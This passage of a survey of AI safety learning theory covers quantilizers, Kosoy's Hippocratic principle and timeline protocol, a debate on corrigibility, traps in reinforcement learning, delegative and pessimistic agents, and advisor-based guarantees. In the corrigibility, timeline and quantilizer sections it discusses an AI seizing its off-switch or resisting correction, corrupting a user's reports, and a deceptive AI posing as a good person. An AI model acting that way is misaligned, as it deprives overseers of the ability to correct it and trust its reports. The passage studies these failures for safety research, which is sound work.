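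With the 10,000 plans above, the risk equals the bound, because the quantilizer picks one of the top 100 plans and the catastrophe is among them. If the learned model had ranked the catastrophe in the bottom half, the quantilizer would never choose it, but the bound holds even if no one knows where the dangerous plan ranks. A quantilizer that kept only the top ten-thousandth would certainly choose the catastrophe. Its bound would be vacuous, because any risk is at most 100%.

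Anyone who relies on the bound has to trust the baseline, but doesn't have to list the dangerous actions or say what makes them dangerous. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected cost does better, so a designer who knows only that the baseline is fairly safe cannot improve on quantilizing.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this guarantee fails. Carey splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden part, which the designer left out. The simple 1/q bound assumes that the hidden part is never positive. Suppose a courier speeds on half of working days, which does 10 units of harm, and on the other half drives slowly and helps people along the way, which does 10 units of good. The hidden part averages zero, so applying the bound with q =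 1/2 would limit expected harm to twice zero, which is zero. But a quantilizer that keeps the fastest half copies only the speeding days and does 10 units of harm every day.

Carey's more general bound subtracts an extra amount for hidden benefits, exactly 10 in this example. If hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and imitating the baseline is the only strategy that has one. If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefits don't, either imitation or full maximization gives a better guarantee than any quantilizer. The best strategy depends on what the designer is likely to have left out.

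Carey's theorem requires a limit only on the baseline's *average* hidden cost, so the guarantee can hold even if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. A commenter on the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote that the guarantee disappears in that case, which is not quite right but is a fair concern in practice. Any sample of human behaviour will probably miss a cost that is enormous but very rare, and then nobody can say what the average is.

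Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a faulty explicit reward. In one, a robot meant to travel forward was rewarded for leaning forward. On all three tasks, a learner that maximized the explicit reward scored well on it but badly on the true objective, and the quantilizers did better on the true objective. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one and learned from samples of the baseline. The experiments are therefore decent evidence against maximizing a faulty reward but weak evidence that quantilizing adds much to imitation.

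There is also a limit on how much quantilizing can improve a system. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model as the baseline, prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. To pick from roughly the top 1%, a developer could draw about 100 answers and keep the best. That takes 100 times as much computing, and the rare brilliant answers come with rare dangerous ones, such as the plan of a deceptive AI posing as a good person. The post concludes that quantilizing makes such a model more useful only to the extent that it makes it more dangerous. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers when the baseline is safe and a little filtering is enough. Even then, training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter by someone who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI.

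MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent chooses from the top tenth of actions at each of ten decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the baseline, so a disastrous sequence that a human would follow once in ten billion tries could become certain.

### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed the Hippocratic principle, a desideratum with the user as the comparator. It says that an AI should not make things worse than if the user handled them alone, in expectation according to the user's own beliefs. For a task that either succeeds or fails, this means the AI must not make failure more likely. Kosoy wants this property because it makes running the AI at least about as good, by the user's beliefs, as continuing to think about better designs, which is one of the things the user could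 do alone.

The formal version looks at each hypothesis about the world and the user. Let V_user be the value that the user can expect under that hypothesis when working alone, and V_AI the value with the AI. Kosoy requires that

the average over hypotheses of max(0, V_user − V_AI) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number, and that this hold whenever someone chooses to measure the outcome. The maximum with zero makes this stricter than an ordinary Bayesian regret bound. Suppose an AI improves matters by 0.2 under one hypothesis and worsens them by 0.1 under another, and both are equally likely. On average it helps, by 0.05. But the principle counts only the loss, which averages 0.05, so the AI violates it for any smaller ε. Large gains in one possible world cannot pay for losses in another.

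An AI could meet the requirement by leaving every decision to the user. Kosoy therefore treats the principle as a constraint, within which the AI maximizes its estimate of the user's utility. To show that such an AI could also be useful, she sketched a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning:

1. The user and the AI share one channel for acting, such as a keyboard, and the AI decides at each moment which of them uses it.
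2. The user regularly reports a timeline, which gives the probabilities that she will have succeeded or failed by various future times if she carries on alone.
3. The AI learns from watching her what she tends to do and how her reports change afterwards.
4. The AI considers taking over for a short period, say an hour. It uses her likely behaviour as a baseline and quantilizes, ranking the possibilities by the chance of eventual success that she would report at the end of the hour.
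5. The AI limits the risk that her report will be false because something has manipulated her or hacked the channel. The protocol counts this corruption as failure. If her own chance of failing within the hour is r, the AI's chance of corrupting the report is at most r/q.
6. The AI takes over only if the expected improvement outweighs this risk. When the hour is over, she gives a new report and the process starts again.

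Suppose the user gives herself a 10% chance of eventual success and a 0.1% chance of failing within the next hour. An AI that keeps the best fifth of her likely behaviour has at most five times that chance, or 0.5%, of corrupting her report. If she would otherwise report a 12% chance of success at the end of the hour, her real chance is at least 99.5% of 12%, or about 11.9%. This is higher than her original 10%, even assuming that corruption always leads to failure.

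The protocol works in short steps because people mostly want help with tasks at which they expect to fail. This user's overall chance of failure is 90%, and a bound of five times 90% is vacuous because it exceeds 100%. A plan for the whole task that ended in a report of success might well have corrupted her. Over a single hour, her chance of failing is small, so an improved report is probably genuine. But over a hundred such hours, the chance of corruption could reach about 39%, so each takeover has to bring a large enough improvement to justify its risk.

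In the discussion of the proposal, a commenter worried that an AI far better than people at evaluating plans could reach an outcome of its own choosing through steps that each look normal. Kosoy replied that the AI isn't pursuing a long-term goal in this way, because at each step it aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that step. The commenter accepted this but observed that the proposal then relies heavily on the user's evaluations.

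If the user in the example is overconfident and her true chance of failing within the hour is 5%, the limit on corruption rises to 25%, and the AI might reduce her chance of success to 9%. The AI would still satisfy the principle, because the principle refers only to her beliefs. Kosoy also conceded that this AI would be weaker than one without the constraint. At chess, for example, it would play much better than the user but worse than a program that only tried to win. Kosoy offered the protocol as evidence that the principle is achievable, but later said that her first version was not entirely right and linked to a better one.

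### Whether corrigibility follows too easily

An AI is corrigible if it does not resist when its designers try to correct it or switch it off. Corrigible agents have been hard to design because an agent with almost any goal can pursue it better if nobody switches it off. A regret bound seems to solve this problem. Seizing the off-switch would be terrible for the user, so it would produce high regret, which the theorem rules out.

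Byrnes finds this argument suspicious. He thinks it hides the hard part, though he does not claim to have found an error in it. Suppose some class of powerful learning algorithms tends to develop its own goals unless a special design feature prevents it. The regret bound would then be false for algorithms without the feature, so a proof could cover only those with it, and would have to explain why the feature works. Published regret proofs contain no such explanations, but Byrnes expects that proofs for very capable systems would be full of them, if such proofs are possible at all.

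This objection matters most if capable systems must belong to such a class. Byrnes pictures Kosoy's learners as updating probabilities on a list of hypotheses, a process with no goals inside it. He agrees that the timeline protocol would be safe, at least in what it sends through the shared channel, if the AI could accurately predict what the user will do and how she will later judge it. But to predict that the user will write down a new idea, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences. He thinks this takes a learner that searches for useful concepts and gets rewarded for finding them. Such a learner might conclude that it would understand the world better if nobody could switch it off. His evidence is that human brains learn in this goal-directed way and that deep neural networks might come to do so.

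In her comments on his essay, Kosoy disputed that her theory covers only a special kind of algorithm. She claimed that to count as reasonable, a reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit for some natural prior. She thinks this is true of deep reinforcement learning too, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or say how fast the regret falls. Those are large gaps for a safety argument. Regret that eventually vanishes is compatible with an early catastrophe, and an algorithm can have low regret on its training reward while doing badly by the user's values.

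Kosoy argued elsewhere that designers who want a corrigible AI have to assume that some part of its design is sound. They want the AI to accept correction because they may have built it wrongly, but a mistake that ruins its alignment could ruin its corrigibility too. The Hippocratic principle assumes that the AI's information about the user's behaviour and preferences is reliable, though possibly incomplete. To resist a correction under the timeline protocol, the AI would need a plan that stays close to what the user might do herself and also ends with her reporting better prospects. Kosoy thinks such a plan is very unlikely to exist.

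This answers part of the objection. The designers put corrigibility in when they assume that the information about the user is reliable. Corrigibility holds only to the extent that correction is good for the user. A bound against the best fully informed policy would allow an AI to resist a mistaken correction, and Kosoy accepts this because she regards corrigibility as neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Byrnes's other point still stands. If he is right about how capable systems have to learn, anyone proving a regret bound for one of them must first show that its search for concepts does not give it goals that conflict with the user's.

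## Irreversible mistakes and guarantees that depend on an advisor

A learner can keep its regret small only if it can recover from the mistakes it makes while learning. For example, an agent might face two buttons, A and B, in one of two environments. In environment X, pressing A fixes the reward at 1 for every later step, and pressing B fixes it at 0, whatever the agent does next. In environment Y, the buttons have the opposite effects. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in without pressing a button.

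Like the cleaning robot with the papers, the agent has to guess. With utility scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that presses A with probability p has a regret of 1 − p in X and p in Y, so its regret is at least 1/2 in one of them. The calculation is the same for every discount factor, so giving more weight to the future does not help. Waiting does not help either in a version from the comments on Kosoy's 2018 essay, where an agent that has not pressed a button within a minute automatically gets the bad outcome. A class that contains both X and Y is therefore not learnable.

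Unlike the robot, the agent with the buttons gets conclusive evidence, but only after it has made the choice that matters. A Bayesian guarantee is still possible if the prior strongly favours one environment, but it doesn't protect the agent in the other.

### Resets and reversible environments

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret grow in proportion to how far ahead the agent plans. Most published regret bounds for reinforcement learning depend on assumptions that rule out traps. Some theorists assume that the agent can reach any state from any other. Others divide time into episodes and return the environment to its starting state after each one.

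A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to redefine regret by comparing the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode, given what the agent did in earlier ones. An agent that pressed the wrong button then has no regret from the second episode on, because no policy could do better from the state that mistake left it in.

Kosoy objects that these approaches assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes are acceptable during training. This is fine for a game or a good simulator, but not for an expensive spacecraft or for surgery if the simulator leaves out important details. She adds that algorithms designed for sublinear regret over broad classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying everything.

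### Why unlimited curiosity is fatal

A weaker goal than small regret is not necessarily safer. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents that only have to do well eventually. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best achievable *from the agent's current position*. Even though an agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard, they proved that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction.

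Suppose the agent presses a red button ten times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. A second environment could behave exactly like the true one until the eleventh press and give maximal reward forever after it. The agent's history fits both environments. In the second one, the agent keeps forgoing maximal reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is optimal in *every* computable environment must therefore press the button an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth, and so on without end. The same applies to everything else it can keep trying. If one of those things has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

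The proof assumes that the agent's prospects in the true environment never come close to the maximum, because an agent with a perfect future would have no reason to look for a better one. The paper calls the alternative to destruction "incapacitation" because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself. That name is a little too strong, since the formal definition would also cover an agent whose surroundings had become safe. The theorem also gives no timescale.

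The agent is reckless because it is required to do well in every computable environment, including very strange ones. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested this, so he never ruled it out. A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward can behave just as sensibly. In one of the paper's examples, a reliable action yields a reward of 0.5 per step, and another action has just failed again. The agent assigns a probability of 1/103 to the hypotheses on which the other action will ever yield a reward. It expects another try to be worth at most about 0.46, so it stops exploring. Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues think its behaviour is reasonable.

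### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy still requires small regret, measured from the start, but gives the agent a source of knowledge about traps. A person who can already do a task knows which actions would ruin it, but much of that knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can learn it by watching an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the advisor chooses the action, and the agent sees the action and the result.

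The theorem makes two assumptions about the advisor, which have to hold in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the value attainable in the long run, and so never enters a trap.
- The advisor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

In the two-button example, the agent can delegate once and the advisor will press the right button. But an advisor who meets both conditions may still perform poorly. No pull of a slot machine is a trap, so an advisor who picks machines at random meets both conditions if ε is less than 1 divided by the number of machines. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would lose a fixed amount per round forever, so the agent has to become much better than its advisor to achieve small regret.

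The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions. The agent knows the reward of each state and has N hypotheses, to which it gives equal weight. Each hypothesis specifies both how the environment responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The algorithm is a version of posterior sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true:

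1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent samples a hypothesis and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis that it still considers possible. If the advisor might take this action under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. The agent updates its beliefs on what it sees, including what the advisor did.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the check in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegates if there are none.

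The check works because the advisor never enters a trap. Any action the advisor might take is therefore safe, and the agent can recognize safe actions by predicting the advisor, without a description of traps. Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action only if it has seen the advisor take it in the same state. But in the published algorithm, the agent can also infer from other evidence that the advisor might take the action.

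When the agent delegates, hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η disagree with the others about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice gives the agent an expected amount of information of at least the order of ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of ln N / (ηε). Without the threshold η, a tiny remaining doubt could make the agent keep delegating. The threshold also creates a small chance that the agent discards the true hypothesis and then enters a trap.

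Kosoy first bounds the regret averaged over the N hypotheses. Apart from a constant factor, the bound is the sum of four terms:

- ηN, for the chance of discarding the truth;
- t/T, for intervals that end in a worse state than the best policy would have reached, where t measures how costly a mistake can be if it isn't fatal;
- √((1 − γ) T ln N / η), for reward lost while following wrong hypotheses;
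- (1 − γ) T ln N × (1/ε + the number of actions) / η², for the cost of delegating.

A larger T reduces the second term but raises the last two, and a larger η reduces the last two but raises the first. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms are of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). Multiplying the average by N gives a frequentist bound of the same order for each hypothesis. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, the bound on its regret falls tenfold and the number of delegations may rise tenfold. Even with that rise, the share of decisions it delegates would fall to a thousandth of what it was. The designer has to fix γ in advance because η and T depend on it.

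The frequentist bound also grows as N^(3/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, it is vacuous unless the agent plans at least 28 million steps ahead, even if the unspecified constant is only 1. With the 2^100 hypotheses that correspond to programs of 100 bits, the agent would have to plan more than 2^600 steps ahead. The theorem therefore proves that learning among traps is possible with modest help, but its bound is too weak to be useful to anyone building a system. Kosoy presents the restriction to finite classes as a limit of her current analysis.

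### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020) wanted a guarantee for environments in which the same state may never occur twice. Their agent, described in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, considers a countable set of hypotheses, which can include every environment that a program could simulate. It takes the most probable hypotheses until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those hypotheses. It tends to ask its advisor (a "mentor" in their paper) when the advisor seems likely to do much better than this cautious policy, and always asks when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

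The safety argument reverses the one about the red button, in which an untested possibility of heaven leads the asymptotically optimal agent to try everything. For any event that has not yet happened, there is a hypothesis that matches the true environment until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can count against this hypothesis, so its probability relative to the truth stays the same. If β is close enough to 1, the pessimistic agent always takes the hypothesis into account, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or asks the advisor, so it does nothing new by itself.

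The probability that the agent ever causes a given event for the first time through an action the advisor didn't choose is at most (1 − β) / (c × w). Here w is the prior weight of the true environment, and c is the weight of the "hell" hypothesis relative to it. With w = 0.001 and c = 0.01, limiting this probability to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The designers know neither w nor c, so they can't calculate the right β, but they can raise it to be more cautious. They don't have to describe the disaster they fear, but a program must be able to detect it within certain limits on time and memory.

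Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the advisor, only that its policy belongs to a countable set the agent considers, but their guarantee is weaker than Kosoy's. In the long run, the agent's prospects are at least as good as the advisor's would be from the same position, and the probability of asking the advisor tends to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes or how often the agent asks. The comparison also starts from the agent's current position, so an agent already in a trap would still meet this guarantee. Keeping the agent out of traps therefore depends on the guarantee about unprecedented events.

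An earlier agent of this kind, from the paper on curiosity, has the same two long-run guarantees but no protection against unprecedented events. Cohen and colleagues tested it in a simulated 10×10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The advisor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, the agent asked for help in about 7% of steps and collected more reward on average than its advisor and three asymptotically optimal agents. The test is a fair illustration of the theory, but an advisor that knows every trap is hard to arrange in practice.

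### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian agents with large hypothesis classes need far too much computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces Bayesian inference with a measure of similarity. It describes each situation by n numbers and assumes that advice carries over between similar situations. Copying the advisor's action from one situation to another at distance d raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L.

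The measure of success is the probability of getting through all T rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for the individual rounds. Regret is the advisor's probability minus the agent's. The *total* risk the agent adds has to shrink towards zero. A small average loss per round is not enough, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds.

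Similarity alone does not make this possible. If the advisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks the advisor in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the advisor never would. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their agent limits how often it proposes a wrong action by keeping a weighted set of candidate policies and asking the advisor at random moments to see which ones fit. To limit the harm of each mistake, it also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the advisor took the proposed action.

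These results leave open whether the agent can also be useful. The 2024 theorem evaluates the advisor in the situations the agent reaches, so it does not count reward the agent misses by ending up in worse situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares separate runs of the agent and the advisor from the same starting state, in Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and irreversible actions. It proves that both the total reward lost and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than time. The table compares these theorems with the Bayesian ones.

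| Guarantee | What the advisor must be like | Quantity bounded | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap; takes an optimal action with probability above ε in every state | Regret against the best informed policy, of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | Of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), with high probability |
| Cohen and Hutter | Has a policy in a countable set the agent considers | Shortfall against the advisor, which vanishes in the limit; probability of causing an unprecedented event | Probability of asking tends to 0, with no finite bound |
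| Plaut and colleagues, catastrophe only | Gives advice that carries over to similar situations; has a policy in a known, learnable class | Added probability of catastrophe, of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T | Of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms |
| Plaut and colleagues, reward as well | Much the same | Total reward lost against the advisor, with T raised to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2) | Grows more slowly than T |

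The exponents make the bounds much weaker as the number of dimensions grows. If one number describes each situation, the 2024 bound allows about 100,000 requests in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, it allows about 720,000, and the bound on the added risk is vacuous. An agent on a road or in a hospital would need a very compact description of everything relevant before these theorems could guarantee it much independence. Kosoy's bound does not depend on dimension in this way, but its finite classes exclude most of the environments that Plaut and colleagues have in mind.

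### An advisor who does not understand the plan

A commenter on Kosoy's 2018 essay asked why anyone should expect a suitable advisor to exist. For example, an AI might be partway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. The advisor's next action could be disastrous, even if the advisor is safe in ordinary life.

Suppose the plan has 20 steps and the advisor has a 10% chance of taking the right one each time. The advisor would complete the plan alone with probability 10^(−20), but the agent may carry out all 20 steps, because each is something the advisor might do. This lets the agent far outperform its advisor. It also takes the agent into states that the advisor would almost never reach alone, and the proof requires the advisor to be safe in those states too.

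Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and traced it to the advisor's unrecorded thoughts. A person's next action depends on their earlier reasoning as well as on past events. Even if the AI had acted exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor could not take over and continue, because the reasoning would be missing. She suggested that the advisor keep a diary of their reasoning, which the agent would treat as part of the environment. The advisor would not build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so an agent that does only what the advisor might do would have to write the explanation first.

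The commenter replied that this is the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning setup, without a separate technique. She offered the diary as an idea that still needed formal analysis.

The diary would help an advisor who lacks information but could follow a good explanation, but it would help much less if the advisor cannot tell a correct explanation from a persuasive wrong one. Kosoy also considered assuming that diary entries have no side effects on the world, but misleading the advisor would be a very important side effect. The other guarantees have the same problem. If a pessimistic agent asks for help in the middle of building the reactor and the advisor causes a meltdown, the theorem still holds, because it exempts the advisor's actions. Cohen and Hutter note that people may avoid some disasters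 only because the actions that lead to them are too complex to stumble on, and that people might not recognize those actions if they saw them.

Kosoy's method is to start with strong assumptions, solve a simplified version of the problem that keeps some of the core difficulty, and then remove the assumptions one at a time. She considers the assumptions of the later timeline protocol weaker than those of delegative reinforcement learning, though the timeline protocol relies on the user's reports of their own prospects.

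### Whether to give up asymptotic optimality

The same discussion raised the broader question of whether learning theory is a good guide to decisions that could ruin a civilization. Kosoy had suggested in the essay that humanity avoids traps mainly because its environment is forgiving. A small group can rarely lead everyone into disaster, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on an untried policy. On this view, human history resembles episodic learning, with each life as one episode.

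A critic answered that people avoid some traps by thinking. Nobody could have discovered by trial and error within one lifetime that CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer, and nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war that way. Suppose an AI gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. If the AI used posterior sampling, it would sample a hypothesis for each interval and act on it, so it would have a 5% chance of starting a war in each interval. If its beliefs did not change, the chance of war within 20 intervals would be 64%. The critic concluded that no asymptotically optimal algorithm would be both useful and reasonably likely to avoid very bad outcomes in our world. On this view, designers should give up asymptotic optimality for such decisions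 and rely on an agent that uses the knowledge it already has, roughly as a Bayesian would.

Kosoy replied that she wants optimality as the *discount factor* approaches 1, not as time passes. Her criterion counts everything from the first step, including the loss from entering a trap. This is a good answer to the theorem about curiosity, which concerns agents that only need to do well from wherever they end up. But the two-button example shows that no agent can meet her criterion in all environments. She accepted this and argued that theorists need an assumption about the world, since otherwise they cannot explain why intelligence works at all.

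Kosoy proposed assuming that the world comes in layers, and that safely exploring one layer teaches an agent enough to enter the next. People already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea, so an agent that had learned from earlier layers would not need to test it. The critic did not object to studying such environments but did not expect the real world to be one. Kosoy herself thought the assumption would be hard to make precise, because it might amount to just assuming that the prior is learnable. She expected a suitable agent to discard the 5% hypothesis before acting on it, and thought that a more careful formal definition might show this.

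Delegative reinforcement learning gives a more definite answer. An agent that sampled the 5% hypothesis would first check whether the advisor might start a war under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. Under the other 95% the advisor never would, so the agent delegates. Under the 5% hypothesis, starting a war is optimal, so the advisor would start one with a probability greater than ε each time. If ε is 0.1 and the hypotheses otherwise predict the same behaviour, the 5% falls below 1% after the advisor has refused 16 times, and an agent with a 1% threshold then discards the hypothesis. The agent never starts a war because it relies on the advisor's judgement about nuclear war, which people reached by reasoning about a war that nobody had fought.

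## Guarantees when the world is more complex than the learner's hypotheses

The theorems about advisors by Kosoy and by Cohen and Hutter hold only if the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Learning theorists call a problem realizable if it meets this condition and nonrealizable if it doesn't. An agent in the physical world almost always faces a nonrealizable problem. To use a hypothesis, a learner has to work out what to do if it is true, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that this usually requires a hypothesis the learner has enough computing power to simulate. But the world contains the learner, people and other computers, so simulating it exactly would take far more computing power than the learner has.

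Other agents can make even a small world too complex for a learner's hypotheses. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob likewise simulates Alice, then Alice has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a related difficulty, the grain of truth problem, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose two players each want low regret against every strategy in some set. A strategy that achieves this may have to lie outside the set. If both players use such strategies, each faces an opponent missing from their own hypotheses. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid the problem by giving all agents a "reflective oracle", an idealized device for predicting one another. But many such oracles are possible, and the agents must all use the same one, so somebody would have to coordinate their designs in advance.

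### A Bayesian learner without the right hypothesis

Suppose a learner has to guess 1,000 bits, one at a time, and sees each bit after guessing it. It starts with a weight of 51% on the hypothesis that each bit is independently 0 with probability 0.6, and 49% on the hypothesis that each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.6. If either hypothesis is true, the learner soon finds out which, and then guesses about as well as anyone could.

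Now suppose the bits alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. The learner first guesses 0, because "mostly 0s" has slightly more weight, and is wrong. Seeing a 1 raises the weight of "mostly 1s" to 59%, so the learner guesses 1 next and is wrong again. The 0 cancels the effect of the 1, so the weights return to 51% and 49% and the cycle repeats. The learner gets all 1,000 bits wrong, although it assigns each guess a probability slightly above 50%. Guessing 0 every time would have got 500 right.

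The Bayesian guarantee failed because neither hypothesis was true, even though the pattern was very simple and nobody was working against the learner. A richer prior would help. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. If part of a sequence follows a computable rule, a version of Solomonoff induction eventually predicts that part, even if no program could produce the whole sequence. But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and the theorem is about predicting a sequence, not about acting well.

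Theorists have also tried adding to the regret bound a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that this usually requires an approximation that is good everywhere, while realistic approximations tend to fail outside particular regions. "Agnostic" guarantees instead assume nothing about the environment and compare the learner with the best policy on a fixed list. Kosoy and Pathak say that in bandit problems the regret then grows as the square root of the number of policies, and they say impossibility results are easy to prove for infinite lists.

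### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy's own fix uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is the *set* of all environments that fit its description, with no probabilities assigned to them. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. The robot can describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well with fixed probabilities, but it can describe the people around it only by a range of possible behaviour, which may depend on its earlier actions.

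The comparator changes too. A policy's guaranteed value is its expected utility in the least favourable environment in the set, and the new comparator is the policy with the highest guaranteed value. If the learner makes T separate decisions, its regret is

T × V − the learner's expected total reward,

where V is the highest expected reward that a single decision can guarantee under the true hypothesis. A regret bound must hold in every environment that fits this hypothesis.

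Suppose every second bit is 0, and an opponent chooses the other bits after seeing each guess. Someone who knows this can guess 0 every second time and be sure of 500 correct guesses. No policy guarantees more, because the opponent can make all the other guesses wrong. (If the opponent had to choose before seeing the guess, tossing a coin for the free bits would guarantee 750 on average.)

A learner has to discover which bits it can rely on. Suppose it starts with 1,024 hypotheses, each of which fixes a different pattern for every second bit and leaves the others open. On the fixed bits, it guesses whatever most of the remaining hypotheses predict. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes and gets at least 490 of the 500 fixed bits right. This holds in any world that fits one of the hypotheses, whether the free bits come from coin tosses, a person or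 a computer running the same program as the learner. If one of the 1,024 patterns is all 0s, the alternating sequence fits that hypothesis, so this learner gets at least 490 bits right, whereas the Bayesian learner got none.

The old comparator would be too demanding here. Someone who knew the true environment could get all 1,000 bits right if they were fixed in advance, but no learner can come close to that if half of them have no pattern. Comparing the learner with the best action in hindsight doesn't solve the problem either. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of environments in which this kind of regret must grow exponentially with episode length. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) acknowledges that assuming less about the world means accepting a weaker notion of regret.

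### Bounds for separate decisions

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves a bound for a learner that repeatedly picks an option, sees an outcome, and calculates its reward from that outcome. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the expected outcome must satisfy. Everything else about the outcome can vary from round to round, even in response to the learner.

One of her examples is a controller that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed but unknown number of leisure trips on average, some to the beach and some to the cinema. How they divide the trips can depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The controller's regret is measured against the setting of the lights that gives the shortest total waiting time under the worst possible division of trips. Over N days, this regret is at most of order √N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

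The bound depends on the number of unknown parameters but not on the number of options, which can be infinite. It also depends on geometry. If the equations are close to ruling out every possible outcome, a small error in estimating them can greatly change the worst case, and the bound becomes very large. Kosoy proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable.

A more serious limit is that the hypotheses have to be equations. Many things a designer might know about people are inequalities, for example that at most 1% of drivers ignore a red light. For one family of inequalities in D dimensions, Kosoy showed that regret can be forced up to about N^((D−3)/(D−1)), which is N^0.9 when D is 21.

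Kosoy and Pathak study a special case in which the options and the outcomes each fill a ball, and their simpler algorithm shows why such learning is possible. The learner keeps a record of the average outcomes it has found the world can produce, and it assumes for the moment that nothing worse can happen. It then proceeds in blocks of n rounds:

1. It picks the option with the best worst case according to the record and plays it for the whole block.
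2. If the average outcome fits the record, the learner has earned at least the true guaranteed value, less an error of about 1/√n per round. The record can only have made the option look too good, and in this block the world did nothing worse than the record allowed.
3. If the average does not fit, the learner may have lost up to the full reward of n rounds, but it adds the new outcome to the record. This happens only about log n times.

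The total regret is therefore about n log n + T/√n. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes both terms of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, as with the player who explored first. The learner may never find out the worst that could happen, but this doesn't add to its regret, because it loses reward only when something bad actually happens.

A better version ends a block as soon as the outcomes are clearly inconsistent with the record. Its regret is of order √T, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The algorithm also runs in feasible time, which the thesis did not attempt to show. Slightly more general versions of the problem are computationally intractable. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.

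### Bounds for planning over time

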